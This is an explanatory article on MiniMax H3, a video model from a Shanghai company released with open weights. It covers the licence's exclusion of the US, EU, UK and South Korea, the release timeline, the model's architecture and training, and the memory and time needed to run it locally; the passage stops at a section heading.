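# MiniMax H3: the open-weights video model whose license excludes the US, the EU, the UK and South Korea

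## What MiniMax released, and when

MiniMax H3 is a video-generation model from MiniMax, an AI company in Shanghai. It generates clips of up to 15 seconds with stereo sound from a text description and, optionally, images, video or audio. MiniMax launched H3 as a paid online service on July 31, 2026, and released the trained core of the model for anyone to download on August 3.

The standard license for that download, the MiniMax H3 Community License, does not cover the European Union, the United Kingdom, South Korea or the United States. MiniMax still sells access to H3 worldwide, including in those four territories, through its hosted API, where customers pay to use the model on servers belonging to MiniMax or a partner.

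A studio in Chicago can buy H3 clips from MiniMax, but the standard license does not permit it to run H3 on its own machines. A studio in Tokyo can do both, subject to the license's other conditions.

### The company

Several computer-vision researchers from the Chinese firm SenseTime founded MiniMax in December 2021 and began research the next month, though Reuters gives the founding year as 2022. Yan Junjie is its chairman and chief executive. Eduardo Baptista of Reuters counts MiniMax among China's "AI tigers", well-funded startups that compete with the country's tech giants and with American companies to build large general-purpose models. It was the second of the tigers to go public, after Z.AI. Its shares began trading in Hong Kong on January 9, 2026, under the code 0100.

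MiniMax's consumer products include the video service Hailuo AI and two apps, Talkie and Xingye, in which people chat with invented characters. Developers and businesses pay to use its models from their own software through its Open Platform. Much of that demand is for the M-series, language models for coding and for agents, which are programs that carry out tasks in many steps. The dated posts on MiniMax's research page run from M2 in October 2025 to M3 in June 2026.

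MiniMax's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) reports revenue of US$79 million for the year, more than 70% of it from international markets. Its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) reports first-half revenue of US$116.6 million, a loss of US$358.0 million, and research and development costs of US$296.9 million. The company had 568 full-time employees. In mid-July, two weeks before the H3 launch, it sold new shares and convertible bonds for about HK$16 billion (roughly US$2 billion).

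In the same results, the Open Platform and related business services brought in 63.4% of revenue, up from 30.3% a year earlier, and customers outside mainland China accounted for 60.8%. Excluding America and Europe from the hosted API could therefore have hurt the larger part of the business, but the exclusion in the Community License doesn't affect that part. Revenue from the four excluded territories is not public, because MiniMax splits its revenue only between mainland China and the rest of the world.

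H3 follows two earlier video models, Hailuo 01 and Hailuo 02. Its name is easy to confuse with that of M3, MiniMax's language model. MiniMax's own list dates M3 to June 1 and H3 to July 31. *MiniMax H3*, a guide from Segmind, a company that sells access to AI models, warns readers about the similar names but wrongly says that MiniMax unveiled the two models together.

### What goes in and what comes out

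For the launch, MiniMax demonstrated H3 with a request that combines a video, a picture and a sound recording. In a written instruction, the user asks H3 to copy a Hitchcock-style camera movement from the video, make the character in the picture sing, and match the singing to the recording. H3 can also edit an existing clip or transfer the movements in one video to another. MiniMax aims H3 at commercial work such as advertising, online shopping, product design and games, and says it is particularly good at rendering text and brand names accurately.

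According to the model card, the technical description MiniMax publishes with the model, a request can include up to nine images, three video clips and three audio clips, with no more than twelve files in all. A request with audio must also include an image or a video. The finished clip lasts 4 to 15 seconds and runs at 24 frames per second. Characters can speak, and MiniMax promises stable results in eleven languages, including Arabic, Chinese, English and Korean.

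H3 is a system of three modules:

- H3-Context-IR turns the user's request and reference files into a structured description of the clip.
- H3-Base generates video with sound from that description, at 768 pixels on the shorter side.
- H3-Regenerate-2K takes the 768p result and generates it again at the higher 2K resolution.

MiniMax published only H3-Base on August 3. The other two modules stayed on its servers, as The Decoder's *China's MiniMax H3 is the first open model* notes. MiniMax said it would release H3-Regenerate-2K once it was ready, and that H3-Context-IR relies on too many hosted models and services to ship as a download.

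The customer in Chicago buys the output of the whole system, at up to 2K resolution, but the developer in Tokyo gets only the middle module and has to either connect it to MiniMax's paid services for the remaining steps or build substitutes. One of the missing pieces is H3-Context-IR, which MiniMax considers critical to the quality of the result.

### Open source, open weights and a hosted API

People use these terms loosely, and much of the confusion about H3 comes from that.

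A trained model is, in practice, a very large file of numbers called parameters or weights. Training sets their values, which determine what the model produces. The main network in H3-Base has 33 billion parameters. The company that trained a model can keep this file private or release it with broad or narrow permissions.

With a hosted API, the weights stay on the company's servers, which run the model on each customer's request and send back the finished clip. The company can inspect every request and refuse it. MiniMax runs automated filters on the text, images and videos that H3 users submit, and may block material that looks unlawful, pornographic or likely to infringe someone's rights. MiniMax concedes that the filters sometimes block acceptable material and miss material they should block. Terms of service govern use of the API, and the Community License does not apply. Atlas Cloud,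 which sells access to video models, tells its customers that anyone who has never downloaded a checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights, never accepted the Community License.

With open weights, the company publishes the file containing the model's weights. Anyone who downloads it can run the model on their own hardware, where the company can't see what they do, and can train it further on material they choose. The company can't recall the copies. MiniMax's *Q&A About License*, posted next to the weights, cites this loss of control as the reason for treating the API and the download differently. MiniMax can enforce protections for minors and copyright on its own servers, but once the weights are downloaded it has only the license, which it can enforce only through the law.

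Open source is a stronger term. It usually means that anyone who receives the software may use it, change it and pass it on. MiniMax has released work on such terms before. It attached the license that ScanCode LicenseDB lists as *MiniMax MIT Variant 2025* to the code for its language model M2.7. That license grants permission free of charge "to any person obtaining a copy" and lets that person deal in the software "without restriction".

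The Community License for H3 is narrower because it grants permission only in the Applicable Territory, which is the whole world except the Excluded Territories. Shinku quoted the license's definition of the Excluded Territories, which names the EU, the UK, South Korea and the US, in a discussion thread on the download page titled *People in the United States of America can't use this model*. Shinku, who was not American, wondered how this could work when Hugging Face, which hosts the download, is in the US.

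H3-Base therefore has open weights but is not open source in the usual sense. MiniMax has used both terms. Its *New Releases* lists the August 3 announcement as "Open General Intelligence: MiniMax H3 Is Now Open Source". Three weeks later, the company told investors in its interim results that it had released H3 "with open weights", which is accurate. MiniMax had drawn this complaint before. *Consider making Minimax Text free software, as license is proprietary*, a forum post about one of its earlier language models, urged the company to follow DeepSeek, Microsoft, Alibaba and others that had released models as free software.

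An organization in one of the four territories can still apply to MiniMax for separate authorization, which MiniMax may grant after reviewing the applicant's planned use and safeguards. The company attributes the exclusion to unsettled rules on AI video and to a copyright lawsuit by Hollywood studios, and describes it as "not yet" rather than "not ever". The first question in the Q&A is why the license is "currently limited to" the EU, the UK, South Korea and the US. That wording is wrong, as the answers make clear that the license excludes those four territories.

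### From July 31 to August 3

In early July, an unnamed source told Reuters that MiniMax planned to release H3 before the end of the month. The company posted a teaser on July 30, according to Segmind.

MiniMax launched H3 on Friday, July 31, through its API and the Hailuo AI app, according to *MiniMax releases MiniMax H3* (van Weelie, 2026). Customers could not yet download the model. In its launch post, MiniMax wrote that it planned to open up the weights "in the coming days", "subject to applicable laws and regulations", to support the open-source community, get H3 working on a broader range of AI chips, and let users build customized versions. The post named no country. In hindsight, the legal condition looks like a hint of the license's country exclusions, but companies routinely use such phrases, and readers on July 31 had no particular reason to notice it.

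MiniMax released the weights and the Community License on Monday, August 3. *通用视频模型MiniMax H3正式开源* (2026), a short item from the Chinese business news outlet Yicai (第一财经), reported the release at 10:55 a.m. Beijing time. It was still the evening of Sunday, August 2, in New York, so American posts about the release may carry the earlier date.

That evening, the Chinese technology outlet Zhidongxi (智东西) published a longer report, *又一国产模型重磅开源！有声视频编辑全球第一，16家芯片及平台首日适配* (2026). It dates the launch to July 31 and the release of the weights to August 3, and directs developers to Hugging Face for the download. It also lists sixteen chipmakers, platforms and software projects that had H3 working on their systems the same day. Seven are Chinese chip companies, including Huawei, with its Ascend line. AMD and Intel are also on the list, although both are headquartered in the US, which the standard license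 excludes.

江 (2026) reports in *英伟达团队下场！国产视频模型开源，硅谷公司上门谈授权*, also for Zhidongxi, that H3 had more than 24 million downloads and more than 300 public derivative models a little over three weeks after its release.

Many accounts confuse H3's launch date with the date its weights were released. Open Source For You's *MiniMax Releases H3 Multimodal AI Model To Challenge Seedance 2.5* (2026) dates the official release to August 3 and reports that MiniMax promised the weights within a few days, which puts the whole sequence three days too late. Van Weelie gets the launch date right, but still treats the weights as a plan in an article dated August 3. Articles like these can leave the impression that H3 launched with its weights, or that the weights came about a week later than they did. They also make it unclear when the exclusion became public. Between July 31 and August 3, MiniMax had promised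 open weights but had not yet published the terms, so praise for H3's openness from those three days was based only on the promise.

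## How H3 turns text, images, video and sound into a clip

One example in MiniMax's model card uses most of the system. It starts with a video of a young man in a bright pink suit holding a black lamb in a sunlit pasture while music plays. A separate recording supplies a calm male voice. H3 has to make the man speak two new lines in that voice and keep the rest of the scene unchanged. The finished clip lasts five seconds.

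### From the request to a written description

The files and the user's instruction go first to H3-Context-IR, which works out how the files relate to one another and to the clip the user wants, and puts the answer into text. For the man in the pink suit, that text has six parts:

- Definitions label the material. The man is Subject 1, the original clip is Video 1, its soundtrack is Audio 1 and the voice recording is Audio 2.
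- A summary names the kind of job, here a video edit that reuses one sound and imitates another.
- A retention analysis sets out what to keep from each file. The man, the framing, the golden light and the other lambs all stay. The music carries over in part, underneath the speech. Only the timbre of the voice recording carries over.
- A detailed description goes through the shot in order. It contains the new dialogue ("Follow the wind, live free" and then "Leave worries behind, enjoy the moment"), the language of each line, and the moment when the man's jaw stops moving.
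- A soundscape lists what the viewer should hear.
- The last part covers background music that the characters themselves can't hear.

A request without reference files needs only the shots, the soundscape and the music. In another of the card's examples, a starship captain watches a fleet depart. H3-Context-IR split the scene into two shots, with a cut at 4.5 seconds, and specified an orchestral score that stops abruptly when the fleet jumps.

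This step alone takes substantial computation. Language models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For the pink suit, H3-Context-IR took in 33,323 tokens and wrote 5,976. For the starship, which had no files to analyze, it took in 5,650 and wrote 2,915.

MiniMax lets H3-Context-IR add details the user left out, as long as they fit the user's intent. A developer who calls it separately gets the finished text back and can check what it added.

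The developer Simon Willison (2026) skipped this step when he ran H3-Base on his own computer on August 4. His prompt was one sentence about a rainbow-colored skunk leaping over a log in a supermarket. H3-Base always generates a soundtrack, even if the text doesn't describe one. Willison found the video impressive but the sound "weird speech-like garbage", which he attributed to giving no guidance about the audio. This was a single clip, but it supports MiniMax's advice not to skip the step.

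Users can supply files in two ways. In first-and-last-frame mode, they give H3 an opening image, a closing image, both or neither, and it generates the rest of the clip. Omni-reference mode accepts a mixture of up to 12 files, within limits that the MiniMax H3 recipe from vLLM, an open-source project for running AI models, sets out in detail:

| Reference | Maximum number | Length | Maximum file size | Formats |
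|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 9 | n/a | 30 MB | JPG, PNG, WEBP, HEIC, HEIF |
| Video clips | 3 | 2–15 seconds each, 15 in total | 50 MB | H.264, H.265 |
| Audio clips | 3 | 2–15 seconds each, 15 in total | 15 MB | WAV, MP3 |

The text prompt can be up to 7,000 characters long. The clip has 32 kHz stereo sound, and its aspect ratio can range from 21:9 (very wide) to 9:16 (upright, like a phone screen).

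### From files to tokens

A ten-second clip at 1344×768 pixels, the standard widescreen size for H3-Base, contains nearly 250 million pixels. Generating them directly would take far too much computation, so H3-Base works on a compressed version called the latent. The compression comes from an autoencoder, a pair of neural networks in which an encoder shrinks the data and a decoder rebuilds it.

H3 has one autoencoder for pictures and another for sound. The picture autoencoder compresses video into a latent, which stores each patch of 16×16 pixels across four frames as 24 numbers instead of 3,072 color values, a 128-fold reduction. H3 then joins each square of four neighboring patches into one latent token, which covers 32×32 pixels and four frames. MiniMax designed the latent to be both accurate and easy for the main network to learn from. After training the encoder, MiniMax trained an additional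 decoder that needs less compute and reconstructs the picture better.

The audio autoencoder handles the left and right channels separately. It turns the 32,000 samples in each second of a channel into 40 latent tokens.

The written description takes a different route, through the H3-Encoder. This is Qwen3-VL-32B, a model from Alibaba that processes text and images and normally answers in words. H3 uses the hidden states from the model's 50th layer instead of its answer. These are the numbers the model has calculated for each token by that point, and they represent what the token means in its context.

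Images and video go through both the H3-Encoder and the visual autoencoder. Roughly, the encoder represents what they show, and the autoencoder records how they look. Sound goes only through its own autoencoder. H3-Base depends on the written description to specify that the man in the pink suit should borrow a voice but not the words spoken in it.

H3-Base combines the text, the references, and the tokens for the new clip into one packed sequence. The clip's tokens start as random noise.

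### One network for picture and sound

The sequence then enters the H3-Omni-Transformer, the network with 33 billion parameters. A Transformer is a stack of layers. In each layer, attention lets every token draw information from every other token, giving more weight to the relevant ones, and a feed-forward network then processes each token separately.

Attention lets the tokens for the man's mouth use information from the tokens for his speech, and lets both use the text of his lines. The chipmaker AMD (2026), which got H3 running on its processors, says this shared attention keeps motion and sound aligned. AMD counts 50 main layers in the network, preceded by two that refine the tokens.

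MiniMax calls the network single-stream because text, picture and sound tokens all pass through the same attention and feed-forward weights. Each type has its own parameters only where tokens enter and leave the network and in the AdaLN branches, which adjust the layers according to the amount of noise.

Attention ignores the order of tokens unless something marks their positions. H3 marks them with rotary position embedding (RoPE), which rotates some of the numbers in each token's attention vectors by an angle that grows with the token's position. When attention compares two tokens, the result depends on the difference between their angles, and therefore on how far apart they are. Each position has coordinates for time, height and width.

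To produce the clip, H3 removes noise in steps, with a method known as flow matching. In training, the network receives a mixture of a real clip and random noise,

(1 − *t*) × clip + *t* × noise,

and learns to predict the direction that leads from the noise to the clip. Generation starts from pure noise, at *t* = 1, and follows the predicted direction down to *t* = 0. A standard run uses 50 noise levels. That means 49 passes through the entire Transformer, one for each gap between neighboring levels.

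H3 spaces those noise levels differently for picture and sound. AMD gives a "flow shift" of 12 for video and 3 for audio. Under the usual formula, a shift of *s* changes an evenly spaced level *t* to *st* / (1 + (*s* − 1)*t*). Halfway through the run, at *t* = 0.5, the video's noise level is still 0.92, while the audio's is down to 0.75, so the sound takes shape somewhat earlier than the picture. *Decoupled Adaptation, Joint Alteration* (2026), a paper on editing with H3, points out that the two still influence each other during the run.

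The right prediction depends on how much noise is left, and H3 takes this into account through adaptive layer normalization (AdaLN). Ordinary layer normalization rescales the numbers inside a network to keep them in a workable range. AdaLN makes the rescaling depend on the noise level and, in H3, on the type of token. MiniMax found that separate AdaLN branches for each token type improved quality with fairly little overhead.

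About 13 billion of the 33 billion parameters belong to these branches. Their outputs don't depend on the clip's content, so someone who always runs H3 with the same noise levels can calculate the outputs once, store them, and leave the branches out of memory.

Many image and video models run twice at every step, once with the prompt and once without, then exaggerate the difference so that the result follows the prompt more closely. This technique is called classifier-free guidance. MiniMax trained the released version of H3 to produce the exaggerated result in a single pass, which saves about half the computation. *Simplifying and Improving On-Policy Distillation for Few-Step Diffusion* (2026), which used H3 to test a method for cutting the number of steps, also describes the guidance as built in.

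After the last pass, the decoders rebuild the frames and the stereo sound, and ordinary video software packs them into an MP4 file. The Transformer takes most of the time. In a test by vLLM (2026) on eight Nvidia B300 processors, it accounted for 51.8 of the 56.9 seconds between the submission of a text-only request and the finished file.

### Why long and large clips cost so much

The size of a latent token makes it possible to estimate how long the sequence is. A frame of 1344×768 pixels is 42 tokens wide and 24 tokens high. Ten seconds at 24 frames per second is 240 frames, or 60 groups of four. The clip therefore needs

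42 × 24 × 60 = 60,480 visual tokens.

The sound adds 40 tokens per second for each of two channels, about 800 in all, or little more than 1% of the total.

The true figure is about a fifth higher, for two reasons. According to MiniMax's developer documentation, H3 only makes clips of 17*k* + 5 frames, where *k* is a whole number, so a request for ten seconds produces 243 frames. The visual autoencoder also works in blocks of 17 frames, which don't divide evenly by four. The MiniMax H3 page in the documentation for SGLang, another open-source program for running models, lists 102 latent frames for a clip of 345 frames. That fits a scheme in which the first frame of each block becomes one latent frame and the other 16 become four. Under this scheme, 243 frames become 72 latent frames, or 72 × 1,008 = 72,576 visual tokens.

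Full attention compares every token with every other, so its cost grows with the square of the sequence length. With the simpler figure of 60 latent frames, doubling the width and height of the picture has this effect:

| | 1344×768 | 2688×1536 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual tokens per latent frame | 1,008 | 4,032 | 4× |
| Visual tokens in ten seconds | 60,480 | 241,920 | 4× |
| Pairs of tokens to compare | 3.7 billion | 58.5 billion | 16× |

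The network repeats those comparisons in every layer on each of the 49 passes.

Longer clips run into the same problem. LMSYS's *MiniMax-H3 on 8×H200* (2026), a benchmark of H3 in SGLang, reports that a five-second clip took 39.67 seconds to generate on eight Nvidia H200 processors and a ten-second clip took 112.44 seconds. Doubling the length increased the time 2.8-fold rather than fourfold because the computation in the feed-forward networks and most other parts grows only in proportion to the number of tokens. A rough fit to the two timings suggests that attention takes about half the time for the shorter clip and nearly two-thirds for the longer one.

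MiniMax took two steps to cut the cost. It redesigned the autoencoder, which by its account made sequences four times shorter. In the last stage of training, it also introduced sparse attention, in which each token draws on only part of the sequence. Most tokens contribute almost nothing to any given comparison. For example, the exact state of the man's cuff does little to help the model generate a patch of grass behind the lambs three seconds earlier.

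The August 3 release ran with full attention only and did not include the code for MiniMax's sparse attention. MiniMax promised that code in a later update, and other developers meanwhile added their own methods. The one LMSYS tested, SubBlock, divides the sequence into blocks of 64 tokens and estimates, with little computation, how much each block matters to each other block. It then calculates attention only for the highest-scoring blocks. SubBlock keeps full attention for the first ten passes, and after that it can drop three-quarters of the blocks.

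This cut the time for the five-second clip by 22%, to 30.90 seconds, and for the ten-second clip by 31%, to 77.12 seconds. The saving grows with length, as expected. The output also changes. LMSYS compared the frames with those from full attention using SSIM, a structural similarity measure on which 1 means identical. The average scores were 0.80 and 0.83. A lower score doesn't necessarily mean a worse clip, because a small change early in the run can lead to a different but equally plausible result.

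### Regenerating the clip at 2K

H3-Base generates video at up to 768 pixels on the shorter side. Most systems that produce larger video enlarge the small frames with a super-resolution network, which typically has no other input. If a brand name on a bottle has blurred into a few gray pixels, the network fills in letters based on what similar blurs usually turn out to be.

H3-Regenerate-2K instead feeds the 768p clip back into the H3 base model, together with everything from the original request, and the model generates a new clip at the higher resolution. MiniMax calls this in-context regeneration because the 768p clip becomes one more reference in the context. If the user supplied a sharp photograph of the bottle, its tokens are in the sequence too, so the model can take the letters from it. MiniMax says small text and fine details benefit most.

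The advantage should be largest when the request includes detailed references. A text-only request includes no photograph to work from, though it may still specify the wording of a sign or label.

The sequence is much longer at 2K. A widescreen frame measures about 2560×1440 pixels and takes 3,600 tokens, against 1,008 at 768p. Full attention over the new frames alone would need nearly 13 times as many comparisons, and the small clip and other references add more tokens. Sparse attention and a compact latent therefore matter even more than at 768p, and MiniMax describes its autoencoder's high compression as the key to 2K output.

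### Training on references and edits

Video companies have usually built separate models for tasks such as animating a photograph, copying a movement and editing footage. MiniMax argued in its launch post that this separation restricted what users could do and limited how well the models generalized, so it trained H3 on many tasks together from an early stage.

Some of that training was conventional. The model learned to generate images, sound, and video with sound from text, with speech, effects and music in one category. The less usual part is what MiniMax calls "generalized reference and editing". In each example, the model gets existing material (an image, a sound, or a video with its soundtrack), a target to produce, and a plain-language description of how the two are related. MiniMax says it used only real, natural data for this and did not limit the relationships to a fixed list.

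The launch post contains no sample pairs, but a hypothetical pair might show the same woman in two places, with text stating that the woman stays the same and the setting changes. If two clips shared only a camera movement, the text would mention only that movement. Over many such examples, the model learns to use the text to determine what to carry over from a reference.

The user can then perform several functions by writing different instructions for the same kinds of input. To edit a clip, the user supplies it and describes the change. To transfer motion, the user asks for the movement from a video and the appearance from a photograph. To use a voice reference, the user supplies a recording and asks for the voice in it. The pink-suit example combines an edit and a voice reference in one request.

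In its developer documentation, MiniMax tells users to refer to each file by a numbered tag and to state whether the file controls identity, style, motion, camera or voice. SGLang runs video editing in the same mode as every other request with references.

The method requires very good captions. Each one has to describe the target clip, how it relates to the references, how the references relate to each other, and how picture and sound relate across several shots. MiniMax built dedicated models to write these captions. It reports that most source material took about 100,000 tokens of processing, which the system condensed to about 4,000 on average. Willison's one-line prompt was therefore very different from the captions H3 was trained on, while the nearly 6,000 tokens that H3-Context-IR wrote for the pink suit were much closer.

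Mixing tasks also complicated the engineering, because references tripled the variance in sequence length. Some training examples took far more computation than others, so a processor with a short example could sit idle while another finished a long one. MiniMax separated understanding the inputs from generating the output and balanced the load across examples, which raised training throughput by nearly 30%.

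Despite a shared training format, H3 does not handle every kind of edit equally well. *Decoupled Adaptation, Joint Alteration* reports that H3 "often struggles to edit existing sounds as instructed", and that its visual editing is stronger. The paper points to a shortage of varied, high-quality pairs of clips before and after an edit, and proposes extra training focused on audio. Another cause may be that recordings bypass the H3-Encoder.

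### Criticism of the design and the missing technical report

*Where is the money, Lebowski?*, an anonymous post on the model's Hugging Face page, attacks H3 as several large models held together with duct tape. It complains that MiniMax borrowed Alibaba's model to interpret prompts, published two copies of its own Transformer when one should be enough, and compressed the sound so heavily that the "native" audio is fake. The post calls for a single network to handle everything. It is abusive and some of its technical claims are wrong, but parts of it are fair.

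MiniMax uses the Qwen weights unmodified and says so in the model card. Image and video generators commonly use an existing language model to encode prompts, which saves the developer from teaching a video model to interpret language from scratch. But it also means that H3's ability to understand complicated requests depends partly on Alibaba's work. MiniMax considers multimodal understanding to have significant room for improvement, and plans to bring capabilities from its own M-series into the next generation.

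The strongest complaint is about the two Transformers. H3-Base comes as two checkpoints, FL2VA for text and first or last frames and Ref2VA for references, and each contains its own full-size Transformer. The Transformers share an architecture but have different weights, and MiniMax warns users not to swap the files. The post also mentions that MiniMax trained one of them for a different task. Still, separate checkpoints are odd for a model whose launch post was titled "Breaking the Boundaries Between Tasks and Modalities". The model card calls them task-specific without explaining why H3 needs both. Singularity, a version by an outside developer that SGLang supports, merges the two into one file, which suggests the split isn't strictly necessary. However, SGLang cautions that Singularity may follow references less faithfully than the official model.

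The post is mostly wrong about audio. Going from 32,000 samples to 40 tokens per second does reduce the length 800-fold. But each audio token holds 32 numbers, according to AMD, so the amount of data shrinks only about 25-fold, much less than the 128-fold compression of the picture. The decoder that restores the waveform is also a trained network, not the simple interpolation the post describes. H3 does have trouble editing sounds, but the compression ratio is weak evidence for the cause.

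MiniMax defends the design by saying it wanted a simple core. It dropped the architecture of Hailuo 02, despite that design's earlier advantages, because it would have added needless complexity to a model meant for many tasks. The company wrote, "Architectural tricks should give way to how the model is defined." A developer, komixenon, reported in *Huge Thanks for Using a Single-Stream Transformer* that H3 was easy to spread over several processors because text, picture and sound already form one sequence, with no separate streams to pack and unpack. Both reactions to H3 can be reasonable because its core is simple but the parts around it are bulky.

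A full technical report could settle some of this. MiniMax promised one "soon" on July 31, but there was no sign of a public copy by early December. *Real-Time Joint Audio-Video Generation by Parallel Adapter Composition* (2026), from October, lists an H3 "Technical Report" in its references without a link. The cited title closely resembles the model card's opening description of H3 as an "omni-modal generative system", so the reference may be to the card. *GenAV-1.5M* (2026), from November, cites the launch post instead.

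The weights and code are public, so outsiders can check the architecture, but they can't check the training in the same way. The model card and launch post don't include the amount or source of the training data, or any experiments comparing H3 with a version trained on separate tasks. MiniMax's central claim, that mixing the tasks made H3 good at following complex instructions, is plausible but rests on the company's word.

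## Which parts can be downloaded, and what it takes to run them

The August 3 download is enough to turn a written description and reference files into a 768p clip with sound. MiniMax's paying customers get the output of a larger system:

| Part | What it does | Downloadable at launch? |
|---|---|---|
| H3-Base FL2VA | Generates clips from text, with an optional first frame, last frame or both | Yes |
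| H3-Base Ref2VA | Generates clips from reference images, video and audio | Yes |
| H3-Context-IR | Turns the user's request into a structured description | No, only through the paid API |
| H3-Regenerate-2K | Generates the 768p clip again at 2K | No, only through the paid API |
| Sparse-attention code | Reduces the computation for long clips | No |

Each of the two checkpoints comes in a folder with its own copies of the text encoder and the autoencoders, so a user who only wants text-to-video can skip Ref2VA. One folder takes up about 145 GB.

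MiniMax does not appear to have released any of the missing parts since. It last reviewed its self-hosting guide on August 26, and the guide lists both modules as absent from the open release. vLLM's setup instructions, *MiniMaxAI/MiniMax-H3*, cover software from well after that date, but they include neither module and use sparse attention from outside developers.

### What local users do without

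The most visible loss is resolution. H3-Base is limited to the area of a 1344×768 frame, a little over a quarter of the pixels in a 2K frame. ComfyUI, a popular program for running image and video models, advertised "2K Video" in the title of its launch announcement, but The Decoder points out that H3 in ComfyUI stops at 768p. For higher resolution, users can send the finished clip and the original references to MiniMax's API, which regenerates the video. That costs money and puts the material on MiniMax's servers, and some people run models locally to avoid uploading their material.

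Local users also have to write the structured description themselves or build a system that does it. MiniMax publishes a prompting guide for this, but the output of the official system, H3-Context-IR, is hard to match by hand. Given a picture of a Japanese family dinner, it wrote a 10,022-token description for an eight-second clip, including the fat marbling in the pork, the shift in focus from the ramen to the people, and the clink of chopsticks on plates.

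The software used to run H3 can add its own limits. vLLM's program accepts either one image with one recording, or one or more videos without a separate recording, so it can't run MiniMax's pink-suit example.

The third loss is the moderation layer. On the hosted service, MiniMax checks both what users submit and the enhanced prompts that H3-Context-IR writes, which can include details the user never typed. MiniMax says the filters cover text, images and video, but doesn't mention voice recordings or the finished clip.

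None of this comes with the weights. People who run H3 locally avoid the filters' false alarms but also lose their protection. Anyone who offers H3 to the public from their own servers has to build replacements. MiniMax tells these operators to require user accounts, limit requests, keep logs and add the abuse controls that the license demands. It warns that SGLang, the serving program it recommends, does not provide those safeguards.

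### How much memory H3 needs

Most parameters in the released files take two bytes each, so the main network's 33 billion parameters should take up 66 GB. vLLM lists the network at 66.3 GB.

Storing the outputs of the AdaLN branches instead of their 13 billion parameters should save 26 GB per network. *MiniMax-H3, AdaLN-pruned*, by multimodalart, reports saving 52 GB across the two networks with "no visible change in output".

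Quantization shrinks the files further by storing each parameter with fewer bits, at some cost in precision. ComfyUI Wiki's *Unsloth MiniMax H3 GGUF Quants* (2026) lists versions from about eight bits down to about two, and *MiniMax H3 W4A8 for ComfyUI* is an independent conversion to roughly four. The published sizes follow the arithmetic closely:

| Version of the main network | Calculation | Expected size | Published size |
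|---|---|---|---|
| Complete, 16 bits | 33 billion × 2 bytes | 66 GB | 66.3 GB |
| Without AdaLN branches, 16 bits | 20 billion × 2 bytes | 40 GB | 40.2 GB |
| Without AdaLN branches, 8 bits | 20 billion × 1 byte | 20 GB | 20 GB |
| Without AdaLN branches, about 4 bits | 20 billion × ½ byte | 10 GB | 12.5 GB |
| Without AdaLN branches, about 2 bits | 20 billion × ¼ byte | 5 GB | 6.3 GB |

The smallest files exceed the estimate because they keep some parameters at higher precision and store scaling factors alongside the rest.

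H3 also needs memory for its text encoder, which takes 51.5 GB at 16 bits, more than the main network without its AdaLN branches. H3 uses only the first 50 layers of the Qwen model as its encoder; the whole model would take about 68 GB. The autoencoders add roughly 11 GB. A full-precision setup for one checkpoint needs about 128 GB for the weights alone, and generating a clip takes more. ComfyUI's standard files use eight bits for the main network and four for the encoder, which should bring the total to around 40 GB.

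A graphics card doesn't have to hold all of this at once. The encoder finishes before the main network starts, so software can load them one after the other. It can also keep the main network's layers in the computer's ordinary memory and copy each one to the card just before use. This way, SGLang ran full-precision H3 on two Nvidia RTX 5090 gaming cards with 32 GB each. The computer still needs an unusually large amount of ordinary memory. For a similar setup, vLLM requires at least 200 GB and recommends nearly twice that.

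ComfyUI says H3 "can run locally on a 3060", a much older and cheaper gaming card. That is plausible if the model is heavily quantized and layers are held in system RAM, but ComfyUI's guide gives no minimum memory or speed.

### How long a clip takes

The following times come from Willison, vLLM, and SGLang benchmarks that MiniMax reproduces in its guide. They used different software versions and did not all time the same stages, so only large differences are meaningful. The clips are 1344×768, except Willison's, whose frame size is not public.

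| Hardware | Settings | Clip | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| MacBook Pro with M5 Max chip | Main network at 8 bits | One clip from text | Just under 45 minutes |
| 2 × Nvidia RTX 5090 | Full precision, 49 passes, layers in ordinary memory | 5 seconds | 9 minutes 20 seconds |
| 4 × AMD MI300X | Full precision, 49 passes | 8.7 seconds | 4 minutes 27 seconds |
| 4 × Nvidia H200 | Full precision, 49 passes | 5 seconds | 75 seconds |
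| 8 × Huawei Ascend | Some passes reuse earlier results | 5 seconds | 55 seconds |
| 8 × Nvidia B300 | Full precision, 49 passes | 15 seconds | About 113 seconds |
| 8 × Nvidia B300 | FastH3, 4 passes, sparse attention | 15 seconds | 10.8 seconds |

Willison downloaded about 115 GB for his test. The encoder and autoencoders account for about 79 GB, which leaves 36 GB for the main network. At eight bits, the network should need only 20 GB without its AdaLN branches, so the version he used evidently still contained them. He ran it one day after the release, before smaller files were widely available.

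Adding references makes a clip much slower to generate, because their tokens join the sequence the network processes. On four B300 chips, vLLM took 87 seconds to generate an 8.7-second clip from text and frames, and 784 seconds to generate a 15-second clip with two reference videos. The second clip was 1.7 times as long but took nine times as long to generate.

Renting the hardware can be cheap. Hyperstack, a cloud company that sells such rentals, generated eleven clips on four Nvidia H100s in 51.5 minutes. At $8 an hour for all four, the clips cost $6.87, or 62 cents each. The whole session cost about $16 because the rental also covers time when the machine isn't generating anything.

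### Running H3 on a desktop or a Mac

In ComfyUI, the user builds a workflow by connecting boxes that each perform one step. ComfyUI supported H3 on the day the weights were released and includes ready-made workflows for text, starting images and mixed references. These workflows use converted files, and MiniMax cautions that quality and memory use can differ from those of the official checkpoint. The 1.0-megapixel setting in the size menu produces 1376×768, slightly over the model's limit, so MiniMax tells users to choose 0.98.

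In *Not supported for Apple silicon*, a thread on the page for ComfyUI's files, one user reported that the eight-bit versions failed on Macs because Apple's graphics software lacked some of the necessary operations. The 16-bit version worked but needed 96 GB of memory.

The programmer known as antirez wrote a separate engine for Apple chips, h3.c, whose documentation calls it *h3-metal*. It accepts text, first and last frames, and mixed references, and offers several ways to trade quality for speed:

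- It can make fewer passes, down to four.
- It can calculate only some of the passes and extrapolate the others.
- It can leave out 5 or 10 of the network's 50 main layers.
- It can merge neighboring picture tokens in the middle layers.

These shortcuts don't always combine well. The combination of merging tokens, dropping ten layers and calculating only every third pass produced colored rings and ghostly extra limbs.

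On an M5 Max, four passes for a 22-frame clip at 512×512 took about 3.5 seconds, against 26.4 seconds for a 29-pass reference. These timings don't show that the engine is hundreds of times faster than the one Willison used, because the clip lasts less than a second and has about 1/22 as many pixels as a standard five-second clip. The 3.5 seconds also exclude encoding the prompt and decoding the video.

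The engine can also read the network's layers from the Mac's solid-state drive as it runs, keeping only two in memory at a time. This cut the main network's memory use from 36.5 GB to about 2 GB without changing the output. Each pass took 84% longer at 512×512 but only 26% longer at 864×480, because larger frames take longer to compute, which gives the drive more time to fetch the next layer.

### How FastH3 cuts 49 passes to four

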